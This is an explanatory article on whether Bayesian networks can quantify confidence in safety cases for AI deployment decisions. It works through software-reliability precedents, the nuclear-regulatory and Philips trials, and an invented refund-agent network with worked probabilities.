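# Bayesian networks in safety cases for AI systems: can they support deployment decisions?

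## What are a safety case and a Bayesian network?

A safety case is a structured argument, with supporting evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a given use in a given environment. Formal safety cases began in the British nuclear industry in 1965, as Feakins, Habli and Morgan recount in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), and have since spread to cars, healthcare and high-rise buildings. Anthropic and Google DeepMind both include safety cases in their safety frameworks, and the UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, set a research agenda for them in 2024.

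A Bayesian network is a graph without cycles whose nodes are uncertain quantities. Arrows show the direct dependencies between these quantities, and a table at each node gives its probabilities. *Bayesian Networks* (Pearl, 2011) traces the idea to the late 1970s, when researchers wanted to model how readers combine expectations about meaning with what is on the page. Some safety researchers now use these networks to calculate the probability that a safety case's conclusion is true.

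### Claims, arguments and evidence

Many safety cases use a notation called Claims Arguments Evidence. A claim is a statement about the world, for instance about a property of the AI system. Evidence can be anything from a test score to an expert's opinion. An argument is the reasoning that leads from evidence to a claim, or from narrow claims to a broader one. The top-level claim is the conclusion of the whole case.

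*Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) sets out a case of this kind for the most capable general-purpose models. Its claim about cyber risk is "Deploying the AI system does not pose unacceptable cyber risk", and two sub-claims support it. The first is that the system, even with all safeguards removed, would not make attackers who use conventional methods more skilled than they are now. The second is that the system poses no risk of novel cyberattacks. These support the main claim only if they cover every kind of attack, so the template includes that condition as a separate side-claim. The condition holds trivially because every attack is either conventional or novel.

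The claim about conventional attacks is still too vague to test, so the template narrows it to particular threats, such as a technical non-expert who uses the system to find and exploit weaknesses in critical national infrastructure. It then replaces the threat with a measurable result, the system's score on a set of "capture the flag" challenges, in which the player hunts for a string hidden in a target computer. This substitution also needs a side-claim that failure on the challenges is a good sign of failure in a real attack. The bottom level contains the scores, along with evidence that the evaluators tried hard enough to draw out the system's abilities.

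Novel attacks cannot be handled this way, because nobody can write a test for an attack that nobody has thought of. Goemans and colleagues instead rely on monitoring after release, a procedure for revising the safety case, and an emergency procedure for taking the system offline. Feakins and colleagues object that the template links this evidence directly to the claim, without an argument explaining why the evidence establishes it. The objection seems right, because having a plan for responding to a new kind of attack does not show that there is no risk of one.

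A specific reason to doubt a claim, a piece of evidence or a step of the argument is a defeater. Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, sort defeaters by what they attack:

- A rebutting defeater is evidence that the claim is false, such as a report that an amateur has used the system to break into a power company.
- An undermining defeater casts doubt on the evidence. Evaluators under commercial pressure might have picked tasks that the system does badly at.
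- An undercutting defeater leaves the evidence standing and attacks the inference. The scores may be accurate, yet a hostile state could have private data that would train the system to do far better than it did in the test.

*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) allows for both absolute claims and marginal claims, an example of the latter being that a system is at least as safe as the version it replaces.

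### Two kinds of probability

The cyber claim contains no number. Goemans and colleagues deliberately kept the word "unacceptable" because they think nobody can yet reliably evaluate a numerical risk threshold for frontier AI. Claims about conventional systems often contain one. Bloomfield, Littlewood and Wright (2007), in *Confidence*, give the example of a software component whose probability of failure on demand, the chance that it fails on a randomly chosen occasion of use, is below 1 in 1,000. That figure is part of the claim. The assessor's confidence is the probability, perhaps 95%, that the assessor assigns to the claim being true. Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments*, define confidence in this way, as a subjective probability. They call a probability inside the claim internal and the assessor's confidence external.

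Barrett and colleagues illustrate the distinction with a weather forecast. A forecaster predicts sun for tomorrow, and past forecasts of sun have been right 95% of the time. The claim is that tomorrow will be sunny, while the 95% describes the forecaster's record and reasoning.

The chance that a component fails on its next use depends on both the claimed bound on its failure probability and the assessor's confidence in that bound. Suppose an assessor is 99% confident that the failure probability is below 1 in 1,000 but makes no claim about how high it is otherwise. In the worst case, the component always fails if the bound is wrong. The chance of failure on the next use could then be as high as 0.99 × 0.001 + 0.01 × 1, or about 1.1%, which is eleven times the claimed bound. Using the same worst-case reasoning, Bloomfield and colleagues calculate that an assessor who needs an overall chance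 of failure of 1 in 1,000 could reach it by being 99.91% confident that the failure probability is below 1 in 10,000. They doubt that real experts would ever express the even higher confidence that stricter targets require.

A developer can therefore choose how strong a claim to make. A claim of "no cyber risk" would be very useful if true, but it is hard to be sure of. The developer may be more confident in a weaker claim, such as that the probability of damage above a given sum is no more than a given percentage.

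The two probabilities reflect two sorts of uncertainty. Engineers call randomness in the world aleatoric uncertainty, such as how many sensors will fail during a mission. Epistemic uncertainty comes from limited knowledge, such as not knowing whether the evidence for some property is conclusive. The two often occur together. Li, Valdebenito and colleagues (2026), in *Aleatory and epistemic uncertainty in reliability analysis*, give the example of wind on a building. The gusts are random, but the engineer's model of them is based on past records, and more records improve the model without making the gusts any less random.

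Software failures are uncertain because nobody knows beforehand which inputs cause them or when those inputs will turn up in use. A failure rate measures this uncertainty. Bloomfield and colleagues recall that some software experts once dismissed talk of reliability because a program that fails on a certain input will fail on it every time, but the argument for failure rates prevailed. There are also doubts about the assessment itself, such as whether its assumptions hold. When a safety case's claim includes a number, that number can express the uncertainty in the world, while confidence in the claim expresses the uncertainty about the world.

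### How a Bayesian network works

Pearl's standard example has five nodes: the season, whether it rains, whether a sprinkler is on, whether the pavement is wet, and whether it is slippery. Arrows run from the season to rain and to the sprinkler, from both of these to wetness, and from wetness to slipperiness. A node with an arrow into another node is that node's parent. Each node has a conditional probability table, which lists the probability of each of its states for every combination of its parents' states. The table for wetness has a row for rain with the sprinkler on, a row for rain with it off, and so on. For a node without parents, like the season, the table lists only the probability of each state.

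The joint probability, meaning the probability of one complete description of the situation, is the product of each node's probability given its parents:

P(season, rain, sprinkler, wet, slippery) = P(season) × P(rain | season) × P(sprinkler | season) × P(wet | rain, sprinkler) × P(slippery | wet)

The vertical bar means "given". If each quantity has two states (with the season either dry or rainy), listing the probability of every combination takes 31 separate numbers, while the network takes 11. The difference grows quickly with the number of nodes, and it matters a good deal when experts have to supply the numbers one at a time.

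An assumption of conditional independence justifies this saving. Once the states of a node's parents are known, nothing else upstream changes that node's probabilities. For example, if the season affects how slippery the pavement is only through wetness, someone who already knows that the pavement is wet learns nothing more about slipperiness from knowing the season. Leaving out an arrow is therefore a claim about the world that can be wrong.

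### One update by hand

The smallest Bayesian network useful for safety has two nodes. One represents whether the system is safe or unsafe, and the other represents whether it passes or fails a test. The arrow runs from the system to the test because the system's condition affects the result. Assessing the system means reasoning in the opposite direction, from the test result to whether the system is safe.

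In an invented example, an assessor is 80% confident that the system is safe before seeing the test result. This initial probability is called the prior. A safe system passes the test 95% of the time and an unsafe one 30% of the time. Out of 1,000 such systems, 800 would be safe, and 760 of those would pass. Of the 200 unsafe ones, 60 would pass. A pass therefore raises the probability of safety to 760/820, or 92.7%. This updated probability is called the posterior. After a failure, it is 40/180, or 22.2%.

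Bayes' theorem, the rule behind this calculation, is simplest to write using odds. The prior odds are 4 to 1 in favour of safety. The likelihood ratio is the probability of the result if the claim is true divided by its probability if the claim is false, here 0.95/0.30, or about 3.17. Multiplying the prior odds by this ratio gives posterior odds of about 12.7 to 1, or a probability of 92.7%, as before.

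A pass by itself therefore settles very little. Here are three tests, all of which the system passes, with the same prior of 80%:

| Test | Safe systems that pass | Unsafe systems that pass | Likelihood ratio | Posterior after a pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The test above | 95% | 30% | 3.2 | 92.7% |
| An easy test | 95% | 90% | 1.06 | 80.9% |
| A severe test | 50% | 1% | 50 | 99.5% |

Passing the easy test is almost no evidence of safety, because unsafe systems pass it almost as often as safe ones. Half of all safe systems fail the severe test, but passing it is strong evidence of safety. Safety reports tend to give the result but omit the pass rate for unsafe systems, shown here in the second column of percentages. Readers need that rate to judge how strong the evidence is.

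The prior matters as well. If the assessor had begun at 20%, a pass on the first test would have raised confidence to only 44%. It is easier to miss that a high final probability can come mostly from a high prior. Bloomfield and Rushby built a small network for software testing in which a correct system passes 98.53% of the time and an incorrect one 33.07%, a ratio of about 3. After a pass, the probability that the system is correct is 99.49%, but their assumptions imply that it was already about 98.5% before the test. They say they made up the numbers, so the example shows how such a network behaves, not how informative real testing is.

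### Several results, several causes

Suppose the system passes a second test with the same pass rates as the first. If the two results are conditionally independent given the true state of the system, their likelihood ratios multiply to about 10 and the posterior rises to 97.6%. If the second test is instead a rerun of the first with the same questions, a system that passed once will almost certainly pass again, whether or not it is safe. The second likelihood ratio is then close to 1, and the posterior stays near 92.7%. A network can represent this dependence with an extra arrow between the tests, or with a shared parent such as the quality of the questions.

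The opposite arrangement, two possible causes of a single result, is less intuitive. The review article *Bayesian Networks*, in *Communications of the ACM*, uses the example of a fire alarm that can be set off by fire or by tampering. When the alarm sounds, both causes become more probable. If someone then sees smoke, fire becomes more probable still. Tampering becomes less probable, even though smoke has no direct connection with it, because a fire would explain the alarm.

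The same thing happens with safety tests. Suppose there is a 20% chance that a system is unsafe and, independently, a 10% chance that the script that scores the test is broken. For simplicity, assume the test reports a failure whenever either is true and never otherwise. The chance of a reported failure is 28%, and after one the probability that the system is unsafe is 0.20/0.28, or 71%. If an engineer then finds that the script is broken, the probability returns to 20%, because a broken script reports a failure whether or not the system is safe. If the engineer finds that the script works, the probability rises to 100%. Before the test, learning whether the script worked would not have changed the probability that the system is unsafe.

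### Why anyone would join the two

The person deciding whether to deploy a system may accept that its safety case is well built and still want to know how sure its conclusion is. Barrett and colleagues start from this question. A written argument lays out the reasons and the known doubts but doesn't include a number for overall confidence, and words are a poor substitute. Bloomfield and Rushby cite the American-backed Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba in 1961, where different interpretations of the phrase "fair chance" contributed to the failure. Numbers can mislead too. Bloomfield and Rushby also cite the loss of the space shuttle Challenger, where managers trusted numerical risk estimates over their engineers' worries about seals in the cold.

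Goemans and colleagues acknowledge that their template treats a claim as simply true once the evidence supports it, although in practice developers will be more confident of some claims than of others. They suggest giving every claim a probability and combining these up through the structure to get a probability for the top claim, which a Bayesian network can do.

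## How have Bayesian networks been used to judge conventional software?

Engineers have used Bayesian networks to judge software since the early 1990s. The most important property of a program is how often it will fail in use. Nobody can observe this before release, so engineers estimate it from factors they can observe earlier, such as development effort, staff experience, reviews, code complexity, testing, and the conditions in which the program will run.

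Some of these factors affect quality, while others are only signs of it, and a network can include both. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission report *Developing a Bayesian Belief Network Model* (2018) gives the example of a manufacturing process whose quality nobody can measure directly. Arrows run from process quality to three indicators: defects found, customer satisfaction and staff turnover. If inspectors find few defects, the process is more likely to be good, so customers are more likely to be satisfied, even though no arrow connects defects found and customer satisfaction.

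Hardware is easier to assess than software because its parts fail at rates that engineers can measure. Portinale and Bobbio (1999) modelled an industrial controller with three redundant channels. They used a failure rate of 4.82 × 10⁻⁷ per hour for each channel's processor, which gives a 17.5% chance that it has failed after 400,000 hours. Their network represents how the wiring combines component failures, and it gives a 22% chance that the whole controller has failed by then. If the controller has failed, the probability that a given processor is faulty rises to 38%. Software has no parts with known failure rates, because its failures come from design or coding mistakes that differ from program to program.

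### Why finding few defects can mislead

In *A Critique of Software Defect Prediction Models* (1999), Norman Fenton and Martin Neil reviewed the existing methods for predicting software defects, most of which relied on the size and complexity of the code. They objected that these methods covered only part of the problem, and that nobody knew how defects in the code relate to failures in use.

Fenton and Neil's companion paper, *Software metrics* (1999), describes data from two releases of a large commercial system with many hundreds of modules. Almost all the defects that testers found were in modules that went on to have almost no failures in use. This contradicts what engineers often assume, that a few badly built modules cause most of the trouble both in testing and after release.

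Differences in testing could explain this. Testers may find few defects in a module because it is well written or because they barely tested it. When they find many, they may have removed nearly all the defects in the module. The data included no record of testing effort, so Fenton and Neil could not check this explanation. The number of failures also depends on how much people use the module.

An invented example shows how a network handles the problem. Suppose 40% of modules contain many defects and the rest contain few. Independently of this, half of all modules are tested thoroughly and half weakly. Testers always find few defects in a module that has few. In a module that has many, thorough testing finds few defects 10% of the time and weak testing does so 80% of the time. If the testers report few defects, the probability that the module has many falls from 40% to 23%. It then rises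 to 35% if the testing is known to have been weak, or falls to 6% if it was thorough.

Fenton and Neil built a larger network of this sort with the company that supplied their data. *New Directions*, an online version of part of their paper, reports the results when they entered high design complexity, inaccurate testing, little design effort and heavy use after release. The network gave a probability of 0.75 that testers would find a low density of defects, and of 0.63 that the density of failures after release would be high. It can therefore reproduce the puzzling pattern and show a possible reason for it. It is still unknown whether that was the real reason in this system, because the measurements of testing effort were missing.

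### Predicting defects in real projects

Later versions of the model came closer to a proper test. *Predicting software defects in varying development lifecycles using Bayesian nets* (Fenton, Neil and colleagues, 2006) describes a network that follows defects from creation to removal. The amount of new code and the quality of the specification affect how many defects could arise. The quality of the development work affects how many of them the programmers avoid. Testing then finds some of the rest, and the programmers fix some of those.

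The number found follows a binomial distribution, as if each defect had the same independent chance of discovery:

Defects found ~ Binomial(defects present, probability of finding each one)

If a program has 100 defects and testers have a 30% chance of finding each one, they will find about 30. They will also find about 30 in a program with 40 defects if their chance of finding each one is 75%. If the programmers fix everything the testers find, about 70 defects remain in the first program and 10 in the second. A reader can't tell from the test report alone which program has more defects left, but can with information about how each program was developed and tested.

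The model represents a project as a chain of phases, in which the defects left at the end of one phase are the starting defects of the next. In one example, the first phase is mostly specification and leaves a median of 93 defects. The second adds 25,000 lines of code and raises the median to 335, and testing in the third lowers it again. A company can rearrange the phases to match its own way of working without building a new network.

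The researchers based the probabilities on published data and figures from partner companies where these existed, and asked project managers and other experts to fill the gaps. Users of the model rate factors such as staff experience on a five-point scale from "very low" to "very high", and the software converts the ratings into numbers.

The electronics company Philips tried the model on finished projects at its software centre in Bangalore. From 116 consumer electronics projects, the researchers chose 30 that had reliable data, had led to a commercial product, were within the model's size range and had key staff available for interview. These criteria probably favoured well-run projects. The researchers entered each project's details except its defect count, then compared the model's prediction with the number of defects testers had found.

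In the first trial, the predictions rose and fell with the real counts, but many were far off. The researchers traced much of the error to projects that extended older software. The model had no figure for the defects already in the old code, so it used a default that was too high for small projects and perhaps too low for large ones. The researchers added an extra phase to represent the old code and ran the model again. The table shows typical predictions from the two trials, calculated from the straight lines the researchers fitted to their results.

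| Defects that testers found | Typical prediction, first trial | Typical prediction, final trial |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 231 | 108 |
| 100 | 276 | 178 |
| 500 | 500 | 525 |
| 1,500 | 1,061 | 1,392 |

The usual summary of such results is R², the share of the variation that a straight line accounts for, which was 0.88 in the first trial and 0.93 in the final one. A high R² does not mean that the individual predictions are right. In the first trial, the model typically predicted more than 200 defects for a project that had 100, and even the final model predicted far too many for small projects.

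The final result is also not an independent test, because the researchers changed the model after seeing its errors on the same projects. They had also collected better data in a second round of interviews. *Project Data Incorporating Qualitative Factors for Improved Software Defect Prediction* (Fenton, Neil and colleagues, 2007), a follow-up paper, reports 31 projects and an R² of 0.9311, identical to the earlier figure to four decimal places, so it almost certainly describes the same trial.

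The follow-up paper includes the full data, with code sizes from about 900 to 155,000 lines and defect counts from 5 to 1,906. Fenton and colleagues give the correlation between code size and defects as 0.78, but recalculating it from their published table gives 0.88. Their figure is the square of that correlation, so 0.78 is the right number to compare with the network's 0.93. Code size alone therefore accounts for most of the variation in defects, and the network's extra factors account for much of the rest. The comparison is slightly unfair to the network, because its probabilities did not come from these projects, while a line for code size would be fitted to them. On the other hand, the managers rated their staff and processes after the projects had ended, and a manager who remembers hundreds of defects may well give the testing or the specification a lower mark.

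A bigger limitation for safety is that the trial compared the model's predictions with defects found in testing, not failures in use. Fenton and Neil had argued in 1999 that such defects are a poor guide to later failures. A model can predict what testers will find very well without showing how the product will behave after testing.

It is also unclear how far the results would hold at other companies. Fenton and colleagues say that experts' estimates apply within the organisation where they gained their experience, and present the trial as evidence that a model can work inside one organisation. But the 2006 paper describes the centre that developed the model and the centre that tried it as effectively separate organisations under one parent company. If so, the trial gives somewhat more reason to think that a model can be moved between organisations.

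### From defects to safety arguments

Predicting defects helps a manager decide when to stop testing, but a safety assessor has to judge the whole system from very different kinds of evidence, including test results, records of the design process and specialists' opinions. According to Queen Mary University of London's *Safety Arguments*, safety standards in the 1990s covered how to collect this evidence but included no method for combining it.

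The European project SERENE (Safety and Risk Evaluation Using Bayesian Nets) ran from 1996 to 1999. Queen Mary University of London's *SERENE Project* gives its aim as reasoning about the safety of programmable electronic systems. Engineers usually assessed such systems with fault trees, diagrams that trace a system failure back to combinations of component failures. Fault trees work well for hardware, but according to CORDIS, the European Commission's research database, they do not fully support evidence about the quality of the design process. SERENE's researchers wanted a Bayesian network to turn that evidence into a conclusion about design errors, which engineers could then connect to the failure frequencies in a fault tree.

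The SERENE project's partners included the French electricity company Électricité de France and the German inspection body TÜV. Neil, Fenton and Nielsen report in *Building large-scale Bayesian networks* (2000) that all the partners built networks to represent different approaches to safety assessment. In safety-case terms, they used the networks to prepare the argument itself. The project also adapted existing network software and produced a 200-page guide, *The SERENE Method Manual* (1999).

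The output of a network like this is hard to check. In *Assessment of a safety-critical system including software*, a paper from the project, Bouissou, Martin and Ourghanlian (1999) point out that the main faults in such systems are design faults, which are very hard to predict. They conclude that experts have to assess the system qualitatively, using several sources of evidence. A network can make the experts' reasoning explicit and consistent, but the probability it produces still comes from their judgement. Philips could count the defects in thirty finished projects, but an assessor of a single safety system has no comparable set of outcomes, and a good system may run for years without a failure.

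### A reactor protection system

Nuclear regulators want a probability of software failure because they use probabilistic risk assessment, which combines the failure probabilities of a plant's equipment into an estimate of overall risk. As plants replace analogue controls with digital ones, that estimate has to include software. *Bayesian Belief Network Model for the Safety Assessment of Nuclear Computer-based Systems*, by Fenton, Littlewood and colleagues, presented a network for part of that assessment. Two of them, Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini, later helped researchers at the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) formulate their approach.

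Brookhaven National Laboratory led the NRC work, with several Korean institutions. The network covers five phases of development: requirements, design, implementation, testing, and installation. In each phase, the quality of the development work affects how many defects the developers introduce, and the quality of the checking affects how many they remove. The software's size and complexity also matter. Defects that survive one phase pass into the next, where the chance of finding them can differ from the chance of finding new ones. If a phase begins with 10 old defects and adds 20 new ones, and the checkers find 40% of the old and 70% of the new, about 12 remain.

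The last step converts the defects left after installation into a probability of failure on demand. For simplicity, the researchers made the strong assumption that this probability is proportional to the number of defects. Fenton and Neil cite a 1984 finding by Adams that a small proportion of hidden defects causes most failures in operation. Two programs with ten defects each could therefore have very different chances of failing, depending on whether one of the defects is in code that runs every time.

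Experts supplied most of the network's content, in three rounds. Specialists in software development and quality control first reviewed the factors and the arrows between them. Experts with experience of digital systems in nuclear plants then estimated how strongly the factors affect one another. Finally, people who knew two systems rated how well the developers of those systems had done their work. One system controls experimental loops at the Advanced Test Reactor in Idaho, and the other is a Korean prototype for shutting down a reactor.

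The experts disagreed, so the researchers filled the tables with probability distributions instead of single numbers. They used published data and the few development records they could get to narrow some of the distributions. To see how much the disagreement mattered, they recalculated the results for both systems without the most divergent opinions.

The network produced a defect count and a failure probability for each system, but the team had too little development and operating data to know whether these matched the systems' real quality. The NRC report presents the exercise as a test of feasibility and calls the use of the results in regulatory decisions "inappropriate". It recommends training the model on real development and operating data. Until someone does that, the figures mostly reflect the experts' beliefs about the effects of good development practice.

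Idaho National Laboratory has built a related network, BAHAMAS, that traces software failures back to human errors during development. It does not need test data, but without them its results depend more heavily on estimates of how often people make and catch mistakes.

### When good news lowers confidence

All these networks combine different kinds of evidence. In *The Use of Multilegged Arguments to Increase Confidence in Safety Claims*, Littlewood and Wright (2007) examined whether more favourable evidence increases confidence, as one would expect. A multilegged argument supports one claim with two or more separate lines of evidence. Theirs supported a claim about a safety system's probability of failure on demand. One leg was statistical testing and the other was verification, which means checking by analysis that a program meets its specification.

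They studied the network algebraically to see how the answer depends on the probabilities in its tables. In one plausible example, adding verification reduced the doubt remaining after testing to a third of its previous level. But they found cases in which adding a completely favourable second leg reduced confidence in the claim.

This can happen when the evidence also casts doubt on an assumption behind the rest of the case. Suppose 1,000 systems have passed their tests, and the developers of each try to prove that it meets its specification. A few of the specifications leave out difficult situations. Those are easier to meet, so the proof usually succeeds whether or not the system is safe.

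| Specification | System | Number that passed testing | Chance that the proof succeeds | Number with a successful proof |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | Safe | 880 | 30% | 264 |
| Complete | Unsafe | 20 | 10% | 2 |
| Incomplete | Safe | 60 | 90% | 54 |
| Incomplete | Unsafe | 40 | 90% | 36 |

Before the proof, 940 of the 1,000 systems are safe, so confidence in any one of them is 94%. Among the 356 with a successful proof, 318 are safe, so confidence falls to 89%. With a complete specification, success is three times as likely for a safe system as for an unsafe one, and with an incomplete specification it is equally likely for both. Confidence falls because a successful proof raises the probability that the specification is incomplete from 10% to 25%. An assessor who treated the proof as independent support would have become more confident instead of less.

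Littlewood and Wright's result is a mathematical finding about an idealised case and was not checked against data from real systems. They leave open whether the effect occurs when real experts judge real systems. The result is still a good reason to give shared assumptions, such as the soundness of a specification, their own nodes in the network. In the invented example, if an engineer confirmed that the specification was complete, a successful proof would then raise confidence from 97.8% to 99.2%.

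### What these networks needed

Fenton and Neil thought the method would work only for organisations with stable and mature development processes. They wrote in *New Directions* that an organisation that collects no basic measurements, follows no defined sequence of work or does no systematic testing could still produce reliable software, but not predictably. The method needs a stable process because an entry in its probability tables, such as the chance of few defects after a strict review, is useful only if "strict review" means roughly the same thing in the next project as in the last.

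Data from past projects are needed both to set the probabilities and to check the results. The defect researchers estimated some relationships from an industry database of about 3,500 projects, but it lacked the staff and process ratings they needed to test the model, so they interviewed managers at Philips. Some answers were still missing, but a network can use its prior probabilities in their place. Fenton and colleagues report good predictions from code size and two or three other factors.

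The predicted quantity also has to be well defined. For the nuclear network, a demand is a plant condition that requires a safety system to act, and a failure means the system does not send the signal to shut down the reactor. The researchers left out false alarms, in which the system shuts down the reactor unnecessarily. With these definitions, two engineers would agree on whether the software had failed in a given event. The NRC team therefore knew exactly what its number meant, but it had few past systems to check the number against.

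## How would a network for a deployed AI system be built, and what does it compute?

The first step in building a network for an AI system is to decide exactly what the network's top-level claim means. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a framework for AI that acts in the physical world, recommends that the claim identify the versions of the system and the model, the tasks, the tools, the operating conditions and the criteria for acceptable risk.

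In an invented example, a shop wants an AI agent to answer customers' messages and issue refunds of up to £200 without asking anyone. The network should give the probability that version 3.1 of the agent, with its current instructions and tools, will pay out no more than £5,000 in wrongful refunds during its first 90 days on the shop's website. The shop expects about 100,000 conversations in that time. The claim is this specific because "the agent is safe" would be too vague to check.

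### Which factors to include

Regulators have already listed many of the factors that could matter. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* is part of a voluntary 2025 code of practice for developers of the most advanced general-purpose models. Its list of possible sources of risk includes what a model can do, such as hacking or deceiving people, and what it tends to do, such as ignoring legal duties. It also includes features of the setting, such as the model's tools, the level of human oversight, the number of users, and the number and skill of likely attackers.

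That list is for models, but a shop deploys a complete system. The same model without the refund tool could still give customers bad advice, but it could not pay them. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, a report based on a workshop with 22 experts, also focus on the whole system, including its tools and interfaces. For a single deployed system, the main candidates are these:

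| Group | Factor | How someone could observe it |
|---|---|---|
| System | Capabilities | Scores on realistic tasks, using the same tools as in deployment |
| System | Tendencies | How often the system breaks the rules in ordinary simulated conversations |
| System | Robustness | How often it fails when testers reword requests, lie or try to manipulate it |
| System | Safeguards | The share of deliberately planted bad actions that filters or human approvers stop |
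| System | Tools | A list of what the system can read, change and spend |
| Process | Training data | Records of where the data came from, and checks of a sample for errors or tampering |
| Process | Strength of testing | The testers' time, methods and access, and the share of planted faults they find |
| Process | Independence of reviewers | Who pays the reviewers, and whether they can publish what they find |
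| Process | Change control | A log of every change, with the tests that followed it |
| Environment | Users | A sample of real conversations |
| Environment | Attackers | Fraud reports, and rewards for outsiders who report weaknesses |
| Environment | Exposure | The number of conversations, and the money at stake in each |
| Environment | Match with test conditions | A comparison of live conversations with those in the tests |

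Some of these are easy to establish. Anyone with access to the agent's settings can list its tools. A tendency to break the refund policy is hidden, so the assessor has to infer it from behaviour. Testing strength is somewhere in between. The European Commission's chapter calls for evaluators who are at least as good at drawing out a model's abilities as the people likely to misuse it, and whether they are is a matter of judgement. It also suggests at least 20 working days for most evaluations, and an outsider can check whether an evaluation lasted that long.

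A builder should group the factors under summary nodes, which is the usual solution, rather than connect every factor directly to the top-level claim. If each of the 13 factors had two states and an arrow into the claim, the claim's table would need 2¹³ = 8,192 probabilities. With one summary node each for the system, the process and the environment, those nodes would need 32, 16 and 16 probabilities and the claim would need 8, for a total of 72.

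Neil and colleagues explain that this saving is possible only if the different combinations of factors that share a summary have the same effect on whatever comes next. In their example, a node for testing quality combines the testers' competence with the product's complexity. This works if a poor test has the same effect on the results whether the testers were incompetent or the product was too complicated for them. A single node for "process" is harder to defend, because bad training data makes the agent itself worse, while weak testing makes the test result less informative.

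### Defining states and drawing arrows

Every state of a node needs a definition clear enough that an outsider applying it would get the same answer. Barons, Hanea and colleagues (2025), in *Reporting Standards for Bayesian Network Modelling*, recommend a node dictionary, which records what each node means and how to measure it. About 70% of the 15 published papers they checked included one. Writing the dictionary can also reveal that two experts have been using the same word for different things.

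Automated driving engineers already define conditions this way. Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance (2025), in *Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance Using Causal Risk Analysis*, started from the ways an automated parking system could fail to detect an obstacle, worked back to the conditions that might cause such failures, and gave each condition measurable limits. Their densest category of fog, for instance, means visibility below 60 metres, and heavy rain means at least 0.77 centimetres an hour. "Unusual customer" would need a similar definition before it could be a state in the shop's network.

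Cut-offs also lose information. If an agent counts as unsafe above one wrongful refund in 10,000 conversations, an agent just over the limit is in the same state as one that grants every refund request. In *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats*, Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) note that nodes with only "success" and "failure" can leave out partial successes. More states would help, but each one adds probabilities that somebody has to supply.

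Arrows should run from causes to effects, as in the earlier two-node network, where the arrow ran from the system to its test. In the credit-card example in *A Tutorial on Learning With Bayesian Networks* (2020), arrows run from fraud to the petrol and jewellery purchases that might reveal it.

A two-node network can give the right answer with its arrow pointing in either direction. The causal direction, from the agent's safety to its test result, is usually easier to work with because the pass rate of safe agents depends mainly on the test. The probability that a passing agent is safe also depends on the share of tested agents that are safe, so it varies between developers.

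A test result also needs a parent for the quality of the test, as with the software modules that testers had barely examined. *Medical idioms for clinical Bayesian network development* (2020) uses the same pattern for a chest X-ray result, with one parent for internal bleeding and another for the accuracy of the X-ray.

Not every arrow is causal. In a network by Neil and colleagues, for example, the frequency and severity of failures together define "safety". Barons and colleagues want authors to state whether their arrows are causal, and found that only half of the networks they checked included such a statement. The distinction matters when someone uses the network to choose an improvement. Requiring better records will help if good record-keeping makes agents safer, but it may not if careful companies just happen to keep good records.

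Builders also need to look for shared causes. According to the workshop report by Jackson and colleagues, most current risk models assume that their inputs are independent, although the abilities of language models tend to rise together. A model that is good at writing malicious software is probably also good at helping that software avoid detection. Even ten inputs form 45 pairs that might be related, so specifying each relationship separately is impractical. A shared parent, such as the model's general ability, can represent many of these relationships at once.

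A network applies to one version of the system over one period. If the shop raises the refund limit to £1,000 or replaces the model, the old test results are about a different agent, though they may still be relevant. Neil and colleagues describe a pattern for learning from past cases, with a separate node for how much the new context differs from the old one. If the difference is large, the past cases have little effect on the forecast.

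### The refund agent, step by step

The shop's network has five nodes. All the numbers here are invented.

| Node | Meaning of the favourable state | Probability of that state |
|---|---|---|
| Process | Good: auditors confirm that the developers checked the training data, outsiders wrote the tests, and the tests ran again after every change | 70% |
| System | Safe: in conversations of the kind the test represents, the agent issues a wrongful refund less than once in 10,000 | 95% if the process is good, 70% if it is poor |
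| Test | Pass: at most one wrongful refund in 5,000 test conversations | 95% if the system is safe. If it is unsafe, 10% with a good process and 60% with a poor one |
| Conditions | Match: at least 95% of live conversations are of kinds that the test covered, and the tools and limits are the same | 80% |
| Use | Acceptable: wrongful refunds total no more than £5,000 in 90 days | If safe, 99% with matching conditions and 85% without. If unsafe, 20% and 5% |

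Arrows run from process to system, from process and system to test, and from system and conditions to use. The process node therefore affects the test result in two ways. A poor process makes the agent more likely to be unsafe and makes the test worse at detecting an unsafe agent.

The probabilities for use are plausible given the definitions. A safe agent would make fewer than 10 wrongful refunds in 100,000 matching conversations, so it would normally lose less than £2,000. An unsafe agent might still lose less than £5,000 if few customers tried to exploit it.

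To see what a pass does, imagine 100,000 agents with these probabilities:

| Process | System | Number of agents | Number that pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | Safe | 66,500 | 63,175 |
| Good | Unsafe | 3,500 | 350 |
| Poor | Safe | 21,000 | 19,950 |
| Poor | Unsafe | 9,000 | 5,400 |
| Total | | 100,000 | 88,875 |

Before the test, 87,500 of the 100,000 agents are safe, or 87.5%. Among those that pass, 83,125 out of 88,875 are safe, or 93.5%.

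The next step is to go from "safe" to "acceptable in use". The shop doesn't yet know whether conditions will match, so the calculation averages over both possibilities:

P(acceptable | safe) = 0.8 × 0.99 + 0.2 × 0.85 = 0.962

P(acceptable | unsafe) = 0.8 × 0.20 + 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.17

Before the test, the probability of acceptable use is 0.875 × 0.962 + 0.125 × 0.17, or 86.3%. After a pass, it is 0.935 × 0.962 + 0.065 × 0.17, or 91.1%. The same method gives the results for other combinations of evidence:

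| What the assessor knows | Safe | Acceptable in use |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 87.5% | 86.3% |
| The agent passed | 93.5% | 91.1% |
| It passed, and the process was good | 99.4% | 95.8% |
| It passed, the process was good, and conditions match | 99.4% | 98.6% |
| It passed, and the process was poor | 78.7% | 79.3% |
| It failed | 39.3% | 48.1% |

An agent that passes but turns out to come from a poor process is more likely to be unsafe than one the shop knows nothing about. The pass is weak evidence of safety, because 60% of unsafe agents from a poor process also pass, and it does not outweigh the evidence of a poor process.

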